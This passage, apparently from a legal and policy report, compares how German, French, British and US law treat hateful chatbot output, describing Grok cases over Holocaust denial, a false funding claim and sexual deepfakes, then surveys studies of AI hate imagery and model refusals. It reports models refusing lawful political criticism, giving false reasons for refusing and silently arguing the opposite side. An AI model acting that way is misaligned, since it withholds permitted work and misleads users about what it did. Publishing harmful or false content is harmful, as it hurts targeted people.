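Of the five countries, India has the strictest requirement for intent and Pakistan the loosest. This difference matters more to users than anything else in the table. The man in the earlier example who posted a crude joke with a taunting caption would be at risk in all five countries. A user who posted the joke because they found it funny would have a good defence in India and Malaysia and a weaker one in Turkey. In Pakistan, that user could face a death sentence if the joke were about the Prophet.

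The removal powers in the last column pose a greater risk to companies than the offences do. The only court known to have acted on a chatbot's religious insults is in Turkey, which has almost the lightest penalty for them in the table. A judge there could remove the posts on public order grounds, so no severe offence was needed. India's removal notices work in much the same way, except that an officer can issue them without a judge's approval.

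## Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States

In France, England and the United States, ridiculing a god or a prophet is not in itself a crime. Germany still has a religious insult offence but relies mainly on its hatred offence, while the United States punishes very little hateful speech. As in Turkey, the best-known disputes over chatbot output involve Grok, but here they concern a false claim about a campaign group, Holocaust denial and sexual images. No court in these countries appears to have ruled on religious hatred written by a chatbot. The disputes are still useful because they raise a question the Turkish judge could leave aside, namely whose statement a chatbot's output is.

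### Germany's insult and hatred offences

Section 130 of the German criminal code punishes anyone who incites hatred or calls for violence against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group, or who attacks the human dignity of its members by maliciously disparaging them. The act must be capable of disturbing the public peace, and the penalty is three months to five years in prison. A separate paragraph makes it a crime to publicly deny or play down the Nazi genocide.

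Section 166 of the German Criminal Code punishes public insults to other people's religious beliefs with up to three years in prison or a fine. Like Turkey's offence, it applies only if the insult is capable of disturbing the public peace, and convictions are rare. In 2006 a court in Lüdinghausen gave a man a one-year suspended sentence for printing the name of the Quran on toilet paper and sending it to mosques. An ordinary chatbot joke about Muhammad is very different from this, but a user who generated obscene pictures of him and sent them to mosques would be doing something much more similar.

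Both offences require intention, but not the malice required under section 299 of India's BNS. As in Turkey, a person who foresees a result and accepts it acts intentionally, while one who foresees it but trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. A developer that knows its model sometimes generates abuse of believers, and has built filters to prevent it, can plausibly claim to have been only negligent. The claim would be weaker if its managers had removed the filters. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, but the authorities can fine a company if one of its managers commits an offence.

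Section 192a of the German Criminal Code, added in 2021, could apply even to a private chat. It punishes anyone who lets abusive content about a religious group reach a member of that group who did not ask for it. Suppose a Muslim user asks a chatbot when Ramadan begins and receives vile abuse of Muslims. The output would fit the description because the user did not ask for the abuse. A prosecutor would still need to find a person who intended this, so the section probably gives the user little practical help.

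The European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against 46 states, has accepted laws against religious insult. In *E.S. v Austria* (2018), an Austrian court had fined a woman 480 euros for suggesting, at a seminar on Islam, that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies. The European court found no breach of her right to free speech. It left national authorities wide discretion to protect religious peace, and agreed that her remark was a value judgement without enough basis in fact. The ruling allows countries to have such laws but does not require them to. In 2022, however, the court ruled against Poland for fining a pop singer who had said that the Bible was written by people who were drunk and had been smoking herbs.

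### The Hamburg order against xAI

On 6 August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. According to the list, the campaign group Campact got a high share of its funds from the federal budget. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly, and asked the Hamburg Regional Court to ban the claim. The court granted a preliminary injunction against xAI in LG Hamburg's *Beschluss vom 23.09.2025* (2025). Each breach could cost the company up to 250,000 euros.

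The judges decided that an average reader would understand the post as a factual claim. Because the claim could harm Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true, but the company submitted nothing to show this. It made no difference that software had written the words. If anything, the judges thought, users would give them more weight because Grok described its statements as fact-based. They held xAI responsible as the operator of the account, and added that the company had in any case adopted the statement by presenting it on the account.

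The court also had to decide whether it could hear a case against a foreign company. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the judges relied on the post itself, which was in German, addressed German readers and concerned a German association, rather than on the mere availability of Grok in Germany.

xAI must now ensure that Grok no longer makes the claim, according to heise online's German news report *LG Hamburg*, and this is harder than deleting one post.

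This is a weak precedent because xAI did not defend the case, the passage on AI takes up only three short paragraphs, and no other court has to follow it. But in May 2026 another German court, the Munich Regional Court, partly granted an application for a similar injunction over an AI-written overview on a search page, which had linked a company to fraud and subscription traps. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 28.05.2026* (2026) prohibits the defendant from making or spreading these claims. German civil courts are therefore willing to act against AI answers that do not come from a social media account.

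Only part of the Hamburg reasoning would carry over to a hatred offence. A criminal court could also treat a post on Grok's own account as xAI's statement, and so reject the argument that the company merely hosted a user's words. But a German civil injunction requires no fault, so the judges did not have to consider what anyone at xAI knew or wanted. Sections 130 and 166 require intention, and it is hard to see who at xAI intentionally incited hatred with a post that no employee had read. The burden of proof also changes, since xAI lost partly because it stayed silent, and a criminal court may not hold silence against a defendant.

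The point about factual authority would help a prosecutor more in a case about Holocaust denial, which is a false claim of fact, than in one about a joke about a god, where it hardly applies. The order also depends on the public account, so it does not settle who is responsible for an answer in a private chat.

### The French investigation of Holocaust denial

French law distinguishes more firmly than German law between insulting believers and insulting their religion. The press law of 1881 sets a penalty of up to a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros for insulting people or inciting hatred against them because of their religion, but it does not punish insults to the religion itself. In 2007 a Paris court acquitted the editor of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo* over cartoons of Muhammad. The same law also makes Holocaust denial a crime, because French legislators treated it as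 a form of antisemitism.

In November 2025 Grok's account posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were built for disinfection against typhus and not for mass executions. The post appeared on a Monday and was still visible on Wednesday evening, when it had a million views, according to the news report *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. The Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an investigation of X opened in January 2025 over alleged manipulation of the platform's algorithms. The German broadcaster DW reports that Grok's account later posted that the claim was wrong and cited the historical evidence of more than a million deaths.

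The investigation has grown since then. Berry (2026), in *France*, reports that French police and Europol searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 and that prosecutors summoned Elon Musk. Musk did not attend the interview set for April, and the prosecutor's office said it would continue without him. Prosecutors have since moved to pursue charges against Musk and X, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X*. The case covers several matters, including denial of crimes against humanity, sexual images of children and sexual deepfakes. No court is known to have decided whether anyone is criminally liable for the Auschwitz post.

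The case is the most direct test so far of whether a hatred-related offence can apply to words that a model composed. Prosecutors must connect the post to a person's intention, and Musk's ownership alone does not do that. A 1982 French statute on audiovisual and online communication covers cases where the author is missing. It holds the publication's director responsible first, if the message was fixed before the public saw it, then the author, and failing that the "producer", a term that courts have applied to people who run online forums. A prosecutor could argue that whoever set up Grok's account is its producer. But the rule developed for human contributors whom nobody could trace, and a court might refuse to extend it to a post that no human wrote.

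The two days the post stayed online may matter more than its creation. Once journalists and officials had drawn attention to it, someone at X or xAI probably knew what it contained. Leaving it up after that was a human decision, and a prosecutor can ask who made it and why.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of X

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates platforms without requiring proof of a crime. It protects a host from liability for information that a user provides, as long as the host acts promptly once it knows the material is illegal. A notice gives the host this knowledge if a careful company could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis. A notice about an obvious death threat against Jews meets that standard, but one about a cartoon that might violate section 166 often does not. The Hamburg court viewed a Grok post as xAI's own statement, and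 on that view xAI could not easily claim that a user had provided it.

The DSA defines "illegal content" to include anything that breaks a member state's law, provided that law is compatible with EU law. The Act relies on national offences rather than creating its own, so a post insulting Islam could be illegal content in Germany or Austria but lawful in France.

Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have further duties. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) cites articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of its services, including the spread of illegal content such as illegal hate speech. X must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A platform that builds in a chatbot must therefore assess beforehand how often it might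 produce hateful posts, and reduce that risk.

The European Commission opened a case on 26 January 2026 to find out whether X had met its duties under the Digital Services Act for Grok. The announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), mentions manipulated sexual images, gender-based violence and harm to well-being. It also mentions illegal content in general, so the case could cover religious hatred, but the Commission did not single it out.

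The case was still pending in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok. She argues that X had no right to leave Grok out, because it is either part of X's service or a related system. That seems correct for the Grok account that replies to users in public, but less clearly so for the separate Grok app. Vergnolle also warns that if the Commission can't secure consequences over child abuse images, whose illegality is hardly in doubt, it will struggle with more contested content. That content includes religious hatred and, even more contested, insults to a religion.

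The Commission has not made a finding on Grok and hate speech. In December 2025 it decided that X had broken other parts of the DSA, including, according to the legal journal eucrim, the requirement to give researchers access to public data. Without that access, outsiders find it hard to count how often Grok's account posts abuse about a religious group.

### Religious hatred in British law

England and Wales abolished the crime of blasphemy in 2008. The religious hatred offence, in part 3A of the Public Order Act 1986, applies only if the words, behaviour or recording are threatening and the person intends to stir up hatred against people defined by their religious belief or lack of it. Abusive material is not enough, nor is a likelihood that it will stir up hatred. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison, and the Attorney General must consent to a prosecution. The government had wanted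 a wider offence, but the House of Lords narrowed it, and the Commons accepted the narrower version by a single vote in January 2006.

The clause that protects ridicule, insult and abuse of religions also protects attempts to persuade people to leave their faith. It would cover the Meta AI jokes about Ram and Vishnu, and most likely Grok's abuse of the Prophet Muhammad in July 2025. A threat against Muslims would fall outside the clause, but a prosecutor would still have to show that a person meant to stir up hatred.

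Some religious groups, such as Jews and Sikhs, have more protection than others because the courts also treat them as ethnic groups, so the racial hatred offence covers them. That offence is wider than the religious hatred offence, since it includes abusive or insulting words and applies where hatred is likely, even if it was not intended. A crude AI-made video demeaning Sikhs could therefore be criminal where a similar one about Christians would not be. Northern Ireland's law applies the wider test to religious groups in general.

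The protection for ridicule applies only to the religious hatred offence, so a user who posts an insult may still face other charges. Hamit Coskun's prosecution for burning a Quran relied on general public-order law. Sending a grossly offensive message over a public network is also an offence under the Communications Act 2003, punishable by up to six months in prison. To be guilty, the sender must at least recognise that the message may grossly offend the people it concerns. The user in the earlier example would find this somewhat hard to deny, because they tagged a temple committee and taunted its worshippers.

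### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to deal with illegal content, including posts that amount to the religious hatred offence. It covers services where users share content with each other (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*), search services and pornography sites. Many chatbots fall into none of these categories. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, confirmed in February that the Act does not regulate a chatbot if it interacts with only one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

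Whether the illegal content duties apply to a text therefore depends on how it was produced and whether it is shared. If a chatbot composes a threat against Muslims in a private conversation, without searching the web, the duties do not apply. They may apply if the chatbot found the threat through a search, and they do apply once a user shares it on a social network. This is why Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's sexual images but not xAI over the creation of such images in the separate Grok app.

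The Act also requires a platform judging whether a post is illegal to have reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the state of mind. If a bot generated the post, the platform considers the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. For a Grok reply on X, that person could be someone at xAI, who almost certainly did not intend to stir up hatred, or perhaps the user who prompted the reply, who may have. If the platform considers only xAI, a post that would be clearly illegal if a human had written it might not count as illegal content.

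Ofcom's investigation of X was still open in October 2026 and, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), will now concentrate on X's duties about illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The case began with intimate images and child abuse material, so a decision may clarify X's duties for Grok without addressing religion.

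In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) accepted X's commitment to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours of a report on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. The targets apply to posts that people report through X's British reporting tool. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first quarterly figures showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how well X removes illegal posts.

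Ministers can now close the gap for chatbots by extending the duties to AI services under section 216A of the Online Safety Act, which the Crime and Policing Act added. The power covers any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, according to *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The government had promised to make all chatbot providers follow the illegal content duties, as reported in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*. In December 2026 it began a seven-week consultation on its proposals, which it announced in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

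The new power concerns illegal material, so it should not require a chatbot to refuse a joke about a prophet. As with India's rules, the danger is that a company facing a fine of 10% of its revenue will block such jokes anyway.

### Protected insults in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from punishing most religious insults and most hate speech. One leading case involved speech played on a machine. In 1938 Jesse Cantwell, a Jehovah's Witness, stopped two Catholic men in a Connecticut street and, with their permission, played them a phonograph record attacking their church. The men were angry enough to want to hit him, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Cantwell v. Connecticut* (1940). In 1952 it held that New York could not ban a film for being "sacrilegious".

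US law similarly protects expressions of hatred toward a group. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish a call for violence only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and the words are likely to do so. A leaflet urging readers to drive Muslim families out of town some day would probably be lawful. States may punish threats against particular people, but since 2023 a prosecutor must show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would see the words as a threat.

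These rules protect a user who posts an insult written by a chatbot as much as a user who wrote the insult themselves. Whether they equally protect the company that runs the chatbot is less clear, because no person chose the words. The company can argue that the model's training and instructions express the company's own editorial choices, or that users have a right to receive the answers whoever wrote them. The second argument is stronger, because the US Supreme Court has long protected readers and listeners, and because it does not require treating a model as a speaker.

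In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son, who had had long conversations with it, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed her decision.

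Courts are unlikely to let a state ban chatbot jokes about Jesus while it must tolerate the same jokes from a comedian, because such a ban would target an idea. The state might be free to impose the ban if chatbot outputs were not speech. A rule requiring all companion chatbots to warn users that they are talking to software would be much easier to defend.

### Whether section 230 covers a composed answer

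A company that loses the constitutional argument may still rely on section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Information content providers include anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes a paragraph in reply to a one-line question seems to be at least partly responsible for the paragraph.

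In applying Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, courts ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website lost its protection for requiring users to answer discriminatory questions, but kept it for what they wrote in an open comment box. On this test, a chatbot has a fair claim to protection when it repeats a user's own slander word for word, but not when it invents an accusation. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated content, but a remark at a hearing has no legal force. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley concluded in the same year that protection depends on the details of the system's design.

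No American appeals court appears to have settled the point by late 2026. Appeals courts disagree on the related question of whether section 230 protects platforms when their algorithms recommend users' posts. One allowed a suit against TikTok in 2024, reasoning that the company's recommendations were its own speech. In 2025 another held that section 230 barred a suit against Facebook's owner by the daughter of a pastor whom a white supremacist had murdered at a church in Charleston. She had claimed that the platform's algorithm helped to radicalise the killer.

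Under the TikTok ruling, the more firmly an AI company insists that outputs are its own protected expression, the harder it becomes to argue that somebody else provided them. The company could avoid this conflict by relying instead on its users' right to receive information.

An AI company can still win a defamation case without the protection of section 230. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge noted that ChatGPT had warned about errors and that the journalist had not believed the claim, and found no proof of the fault that American defamation law requires. The Hamburg court reached the opposite result, partly because Grok had presented its statements as based on facts.

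### The suit over a removed hijab

American law gives believers no claim for an insult to their religion, so anyone suing over religious harm has to describe it as some other wrong. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, filed a suit of this kind against xAI and X in a federal court in California on 18 November 2026. The headline of a report in the Brazilian newspaper Estadão, *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*, says she is suing over Grok montages that remove the hijab. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the fullest account of the 47-page complaint. The complaint's allegations are unproven.

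According to the complaint, Al-Khatahtbeh had posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. In early January 2026, several users commented below it asking Grok for sexually explicit versions, which Grok's account posted. Some showed her in a bikini or lingerie, one showed her without her hijab and clothing, and others had a racial slur and a derogatory word on her forehead. She alleges that removing the hijab "specifically targeted her religious presentation and identity".

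None of her seven claims is for religious insult or discrimination. The first relies on a Californian statute about distributing sexual images without consent. In four others, she alleges that Grok was a badly designed or carelessly run product, or that the companies failed to warn people about it or to carry out a duty they had taken on. The last two are for negligent and intentional infliction of emotional distress. The hijab matters as evidence of how serious the harm was. If Grok had removed only her headscarf, the first claim would almost certainly fail, although many Muslim women would regard that picture as a grave violation.

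The religious harm fits best under the intentional distress claim, but a 1988 US Supreme Court decision is an obstacle. The Court held that the evangelist Jerry Falwell could not recover damages for distress over an obscene parody in *Hustler* magazine, because he was a public figure and nobody would have taken the parody for fact. Al-Khatahtbeh may also be a public figure, but a realistic altered photograph differs from an obvious parody, and it uses her own body rather than making a joke about her.

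Her lawyers argue in the complaint that "a user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself." If the court agrees with them about authorship, section 230 will probably not protect the companies. xAI could reply that the users chose the target and the alteration, and that Grok only followed their instructions. That argument is stronger here than in Campact's case, where nothing suggests that the user asked for the false claim. But Grok still generated all the altered parts of the image and posted the result from its own account.

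The complaint also depends on what the companies did after Al-Khatahtbeh reported the images. She says she reported them on about 2 January, and that the companies hid them from her but not from other users. She says some were still public on 20 March. If she can prove this, it will be stronger evidence against the companies than the original posts, because by then they could have known which pictures were causing harm. She wants damages of up to $250,000 per violation and an order requiring the companies to refuse prompts to undress identifiable people and to remove reported images within 72 hours.

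In an earlier suit with a similar religious element, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, says Grok produced pictures of her in a bikini with swastikas on it. The Star's *Mother of Elon Musk's child sues his AI company* (2026) notes that she is Jewish. Both women can sue because the images show them personally.

### Authorship, intent and notice compared

The table compares the four countries for a hateful post that a chatbot makes from its own public account.

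| Country | Whose statement is it? | Intent needed for a hatred offence | What changes after notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The account operator's, in one civil ruling | Intention, including a risk that someone foresaw and accepted | A court can ban repetition; a manager who leaves the post up may be accepting the harm |
| France | Undecided, with a criminal case under way | Intention | Leaving the post up may become evidence against whoever decided to do so |
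| United Kingdom | Undecided; platforms consider whoever controls the bot | Intention to stir up religious hatred | X must remove illegal posts quickly |
| United States | Undecided; users' right to receive it may protect it anyway | For incitement, intention to cause imminent lawless action | Little for a user's content; for a company's own content, notice may help to prove fault |

The first example is the earlier user who posts a crude joke about a Hindu god, tags a temple committee and taunts the worshippers. An Indian court could convict this user if it found malice. In Germany the result would depend on whether the post could disturb the public peace, which is doubtful for one joke. In England the religious hatred offence would not apply, though the Communications Act might. A French court could convict only if it treated the taunt as an attack on the worshippers themselves. An American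 prosecutor would have no case unless the caption contained a real threat.

Suppose that Grok's account, in reply to a neutral question, urges readers to burn down a named mosque tonight. The words could meet the description of a hatred offence or incitement in all four countries, but no human intended them. The law treats the company more leniently than it would treat a person who typed the same sentence. That changes if an employee reads the post, understands it and decides to leave it up. In Germany, that employee may have accepted the risk of violence. In England, a prosecutor would still have to show that the employee wanted to stir up hatred, and an employee who only wanted to avoid losing traffic would have a defence to that charge.

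## Measurements of harm and of what models refuse to say

Complaints and police cases are a poor guide to how often AI produces hateful material about religion. Some researchers therefore collect AI-made posts from social media and count how many people saw them. Others send identical requests to several models and record how often each refuses.

### AI-made images of Muslims in India

The most detailed count for India is in *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* (2025), by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank. The Center studied 297 public accounts that posted in Hindi or English (146 on X, 92 on Instagram and 59 on Facebook). It chose accounts with extreme right-wing views, a steady record of hateful posts, many followers and high engagement. It found 1,326 posts from May 2023 to May 2025 that used AI-made images or video and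 were explicitly hateful towards Muslims.

The researchers chose accounts deliberately rather than at random. This is a reasonable way to study what such images look like, but it can't show what share of AI images in India are hateful or what share of hateful posts use AI. The researchers also looked only for anti-Muslim material, so the study does not compare religions.

They gave each post one main theme. Conspiracy posts showed Muslims plotting against Hindus, for instance by sabotaging trains ("Rail Jihad"). Dehumanising posts, such as pictures of snakes in skullcaps, made up 23.4% of the set according to ThePrint, or about 310 posts. A third category sexualised Muslim women, and a fourth turned violence against Muslims into attractive pictures, sometimes in the soft cartoon style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. The rest went into a fifth category.

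These themes target Muslims as people more than Islam as a religion, so the enmity offence in section 196 of the BNS fits them better than the insult offence in section 299. Not every post would be a crime, though, because Indian courts require an intention to promote enmity. The researchers counted content that a reasonable person could foresee increasing hostility towards a protected group.

The accounts posted little of this material before June 2024. Posting then rose sharply, peaking in September 2024, when the railway conspiracy theory was circulating, and in March 2025, when Ghibli-style pictures were in fashion. The researchers attribute the rise to easier tools, noting that OpenAI built its image generator into ChatGPT in September 2023. The nine-month delay suggests that availability was only part of the cause. The peaks fit a simpler explanation, that people used the tools to illustrate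 whatever was already popular.

The posts drew 27.3 million "engagements", but 24.5 million of these were views, nearly all of them on X. Without views, the total falls to about 2.8 million likes, comments and shares, or roughly 2,100 per post. Instagram then replaces X as the leading platform, with about 1.8 million interactions against 772,000 on X and 143,000 on Facebook.

Sexualised images of Muslim women drew the most engagement of any theme, at 6.7 million. Two other themes drew 6.4 million and 6 million, according to *Synthetic Hate*, The Mooknayak's news report on the study. A few widely viewed posts on X could account for these gaps.

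Such totals depend on which posts a study selects. CyberWell's *AI Generated Antisemitism* (2026) covers 307 AI-made antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026 on Meta's platforms, TikTok, X and YouTube. In its announcement of the results, CyberWell (2026) reported more than 30 million views, or about 100,000 per post, compared with an average of about 47,000 for the posts on X in the Indian study. The difference does not mean that AI-made antisemitism spreads further, since each group chose its own posts and CyberWell included two large video platforms.

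### Why engagement does not prove violence or a crime

A view means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen. The viewer may have been horrified, scrolled past, or already held the same opinion. Shares are somewhat better evidence of approval, but people also share posts to condemn them.

To show that such images cause violence, researchers would have to compare similar places or periods in which people saw more or fewer of them, and rule out other causes. The Indian study warns of physical violence but does not make this comparison. Other causes would be hard to rule out. Police blamed AI posts for the clashes in Ujjain, but the plan to demolish part of a mosque had already given people a reason to protest.

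Engagement does not prove a crime either. Section 299 requires a malicious intent to outrage believers, however many people view the insult. Reach can still count against a speaker, as in the case of the television anchor Amish Devgan.

Politicians with tens of millions of followers can reach large audiences without an image generator, so a count of in-person speeches helps put the AI images in proportion. *Social Media and Hate Speech in India* (2025), by India Hate Lab, a project of the same think tank, documents 1,165 hate speech events in 2024, up from 668 in 2023. Researchers traced 995 of them to a first video or live stream on social media. For 266 of these, official accounts streamed speeches by senior BJP leaders live on YouTube, Facebook and X at the same time, mainly during the general election of April to June. Modi gave 67 of the year's recorded speeches.

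The researchers tested removal on a set of videos separate from the 266 election speeches. In mid-January 2025 they reported 183 videos of speeches that they considered likely to encourage violence, including explicit calls for it. Of these, 135 were on Facebook, 43 on YouTube and five on Instagram. Three weeks later, Facebook had removed three, and the other 180 were still online.

The think tank also found that, of 187 posts with AI images reported for breaking platform rules, only one had been removed, on X. By contrast, X complied with about 91% of the Indian government's removal requests in the first half of 2025. The two figures cover different material, and many of the government's requests may have been well founded, but the figures still suggest that a platform responds far more readily to government requests than to ordinary complaints.

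India Hate Lab uses a United Nations definition of hate speech that includes any pejorative language about people because of their religion, which is wider than the Indian offences. It also draws on a stricter UN test that considers intent and the likelihood of harm, but its classifications are not court rulings. The project monitors Hindu nationalist groups and counts speeches against Muslims and Christians, so its totals cannot be used for comparison with hate speech by or against other groups. The number of events rose again in 2025, to 1,318, according to its report *Hate Speech Events in India 2025* (2026), and 1,278 of them first appeared on social media.

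### Tests with controversial but lawful requests

None of this measures how readily a model will produce hateful material. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has tested model refusals since February 2024. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the three companies included in both its first test and its larger 2025 test. In the first, Anthropic's model refused 64% of prompts, Google's 54% and OpenAI's 29%, an average of 49%.

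For the later test, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 prompts to each of eight models in August and September 2025. The prompts concerned lawful but disputed subjects, such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments and who is responsible for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The researchers asked for arguments for a position in 24 prompts and for a Facebook post promoting one in the other 40. They counted answers that contradicted the request as refusals, but not answers that added counterarguments.

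| Company and model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 0% | 32% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 42% | 27% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 25% | 60% | 47% |

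Models from all three companies in the first test now refused less often, but the researchers had also changed the prompts, so easier questions may explain part of the drop. Most models were more willing to explain a view than to write propaganda for it. Only the two Chinese models refused to give arguments, and they did so only on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. This is the best evidence in these tests that a state's speech rules affect what a model will write.

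The examples the researchers list do not include a request to mock a religion. The researchers also sent each prompt only once and only in English. A request that fails once might succeed on a second attempt, as it did for some users of Meta AI.

Company rules give some indication of how models might treat religion. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that seven of the eight companies ban hateful content, the exception being xAI. Mistral AI bans hate or discrimination based on religion and other traits, so its rule mainly protects people. DeepSeek bans content that is "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar", so a crude joke about a god could break its rule even if it harms no believer.

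A refusal count can miss cases in which a model appears to comply but writes something else. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University looked for such cases in a companion chapter for Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. They took 50 headlines from 30 news outlets popular in the United States and used software to turn them into 264 questions. They then asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to answer each question both yes and no, and to write a social media post for each side.

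No model refused a request, but when Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each argued "yes" 22% of the time. When asked to argue "yes", they argued "no" 11% and 13% of the time, respectively. Grok and Gemini seldom switched sides. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4o also judged which side each post took, and it agreed with human judges 89% of the time. Judging errors can't as easily explain the large difference between models.

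The results cover 19 topics, none of them religion. If models also sidestep requests about religion without saying so, a user who asks for a sharp satire of a temple's finances might get a respectful post about charity instead. A study that searched only for the words "I can't help with that" would count this response as fulfilling the request.

### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

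The Oversight Board published the largest test of political requests, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, in July 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and that Meta funds through a trust. In March, its researchers tested ten models from six companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

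The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. Each place had four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government in general.

They used seven prompts for every target. Two asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. Of the last two, one asked for a justification of violence and the other for a satirical limerick about it. The researchers ran each prompt five times and obtained 13,524 responses, rather than the 14,000 they would have had without technical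 failures.

The researchers sent all prompts in English from an internet address in Australia. They used the companies' APIs, switched off the cloud providers' additional filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. This tested the underlying models, and an ordinary chatbot with its own instructions and filters might behave differently.

For flyers and limericks, the models refused on average 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Flattering or neutral answers also counted as refusals. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the estimated odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a wide range of about 3 to 27.

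The other prompts showed no such gap. The models refused 41% of requests for an opinion in both groups. They refused requests involving violence 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones.

Refusal rates for flyers and limericks differed greatly between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. GPT-5.2 refused 23% for permissive places and 24% for restrictive ones. The rate was much higher for restrictive places than for permissive ones with Llama 4 Maverick (30% against 0%), Gemini 3 Pro (30% against 1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (59% against 16%). The report's separate breakdown for Taiwan gives conflicting rates for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, including refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, so the figures for those models are less certain than the averages.

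Some refusals referred to local law. Gemini 3 Pro declined to make a flyer about the king of Thailand, citing the country's ban on insulting the monarchy. Such explanations are poor evidence of why a model refused, because it generates them in the same way as any other text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes claimed not to make protest material about any political leader, but it produced all five flyers requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

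The results for Taiwan and Turkey suggest that the models do not simply follow local law. Taiwan protects political speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. The island is a sensitive subject because China claims it. In Turkey, insulting the president can lead to prison, and a court had blocked Grok's posts partly on that ground, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each produced all five flyers against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

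Some of the caution may be meant to protect the user. The models advised against protesting in restrictive places 232 times, and 57% of those responses mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for permissive places. A warning that protesters in Saudi Arabia may go to prison is much more useful to someone in Riyadh than to someone planning a march in Brisbane.

The test did not cover India or religion, so the 34% figure is not an estimate of how often models refuse to criticise Islam or Hinduism. It does show that a model can be more cautious about a subject that is dangerous to discuss in one country, even when the user is in another. Something similar could happen with jokes about Muhammad, which can bring a death sentence in Pakistan but are lawful in England. But Muslims live in many countries with very different speech laws, so a model has no single national rule to follow,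 as it does for the king of Thailand.

### Books that Americans wanted to restrict

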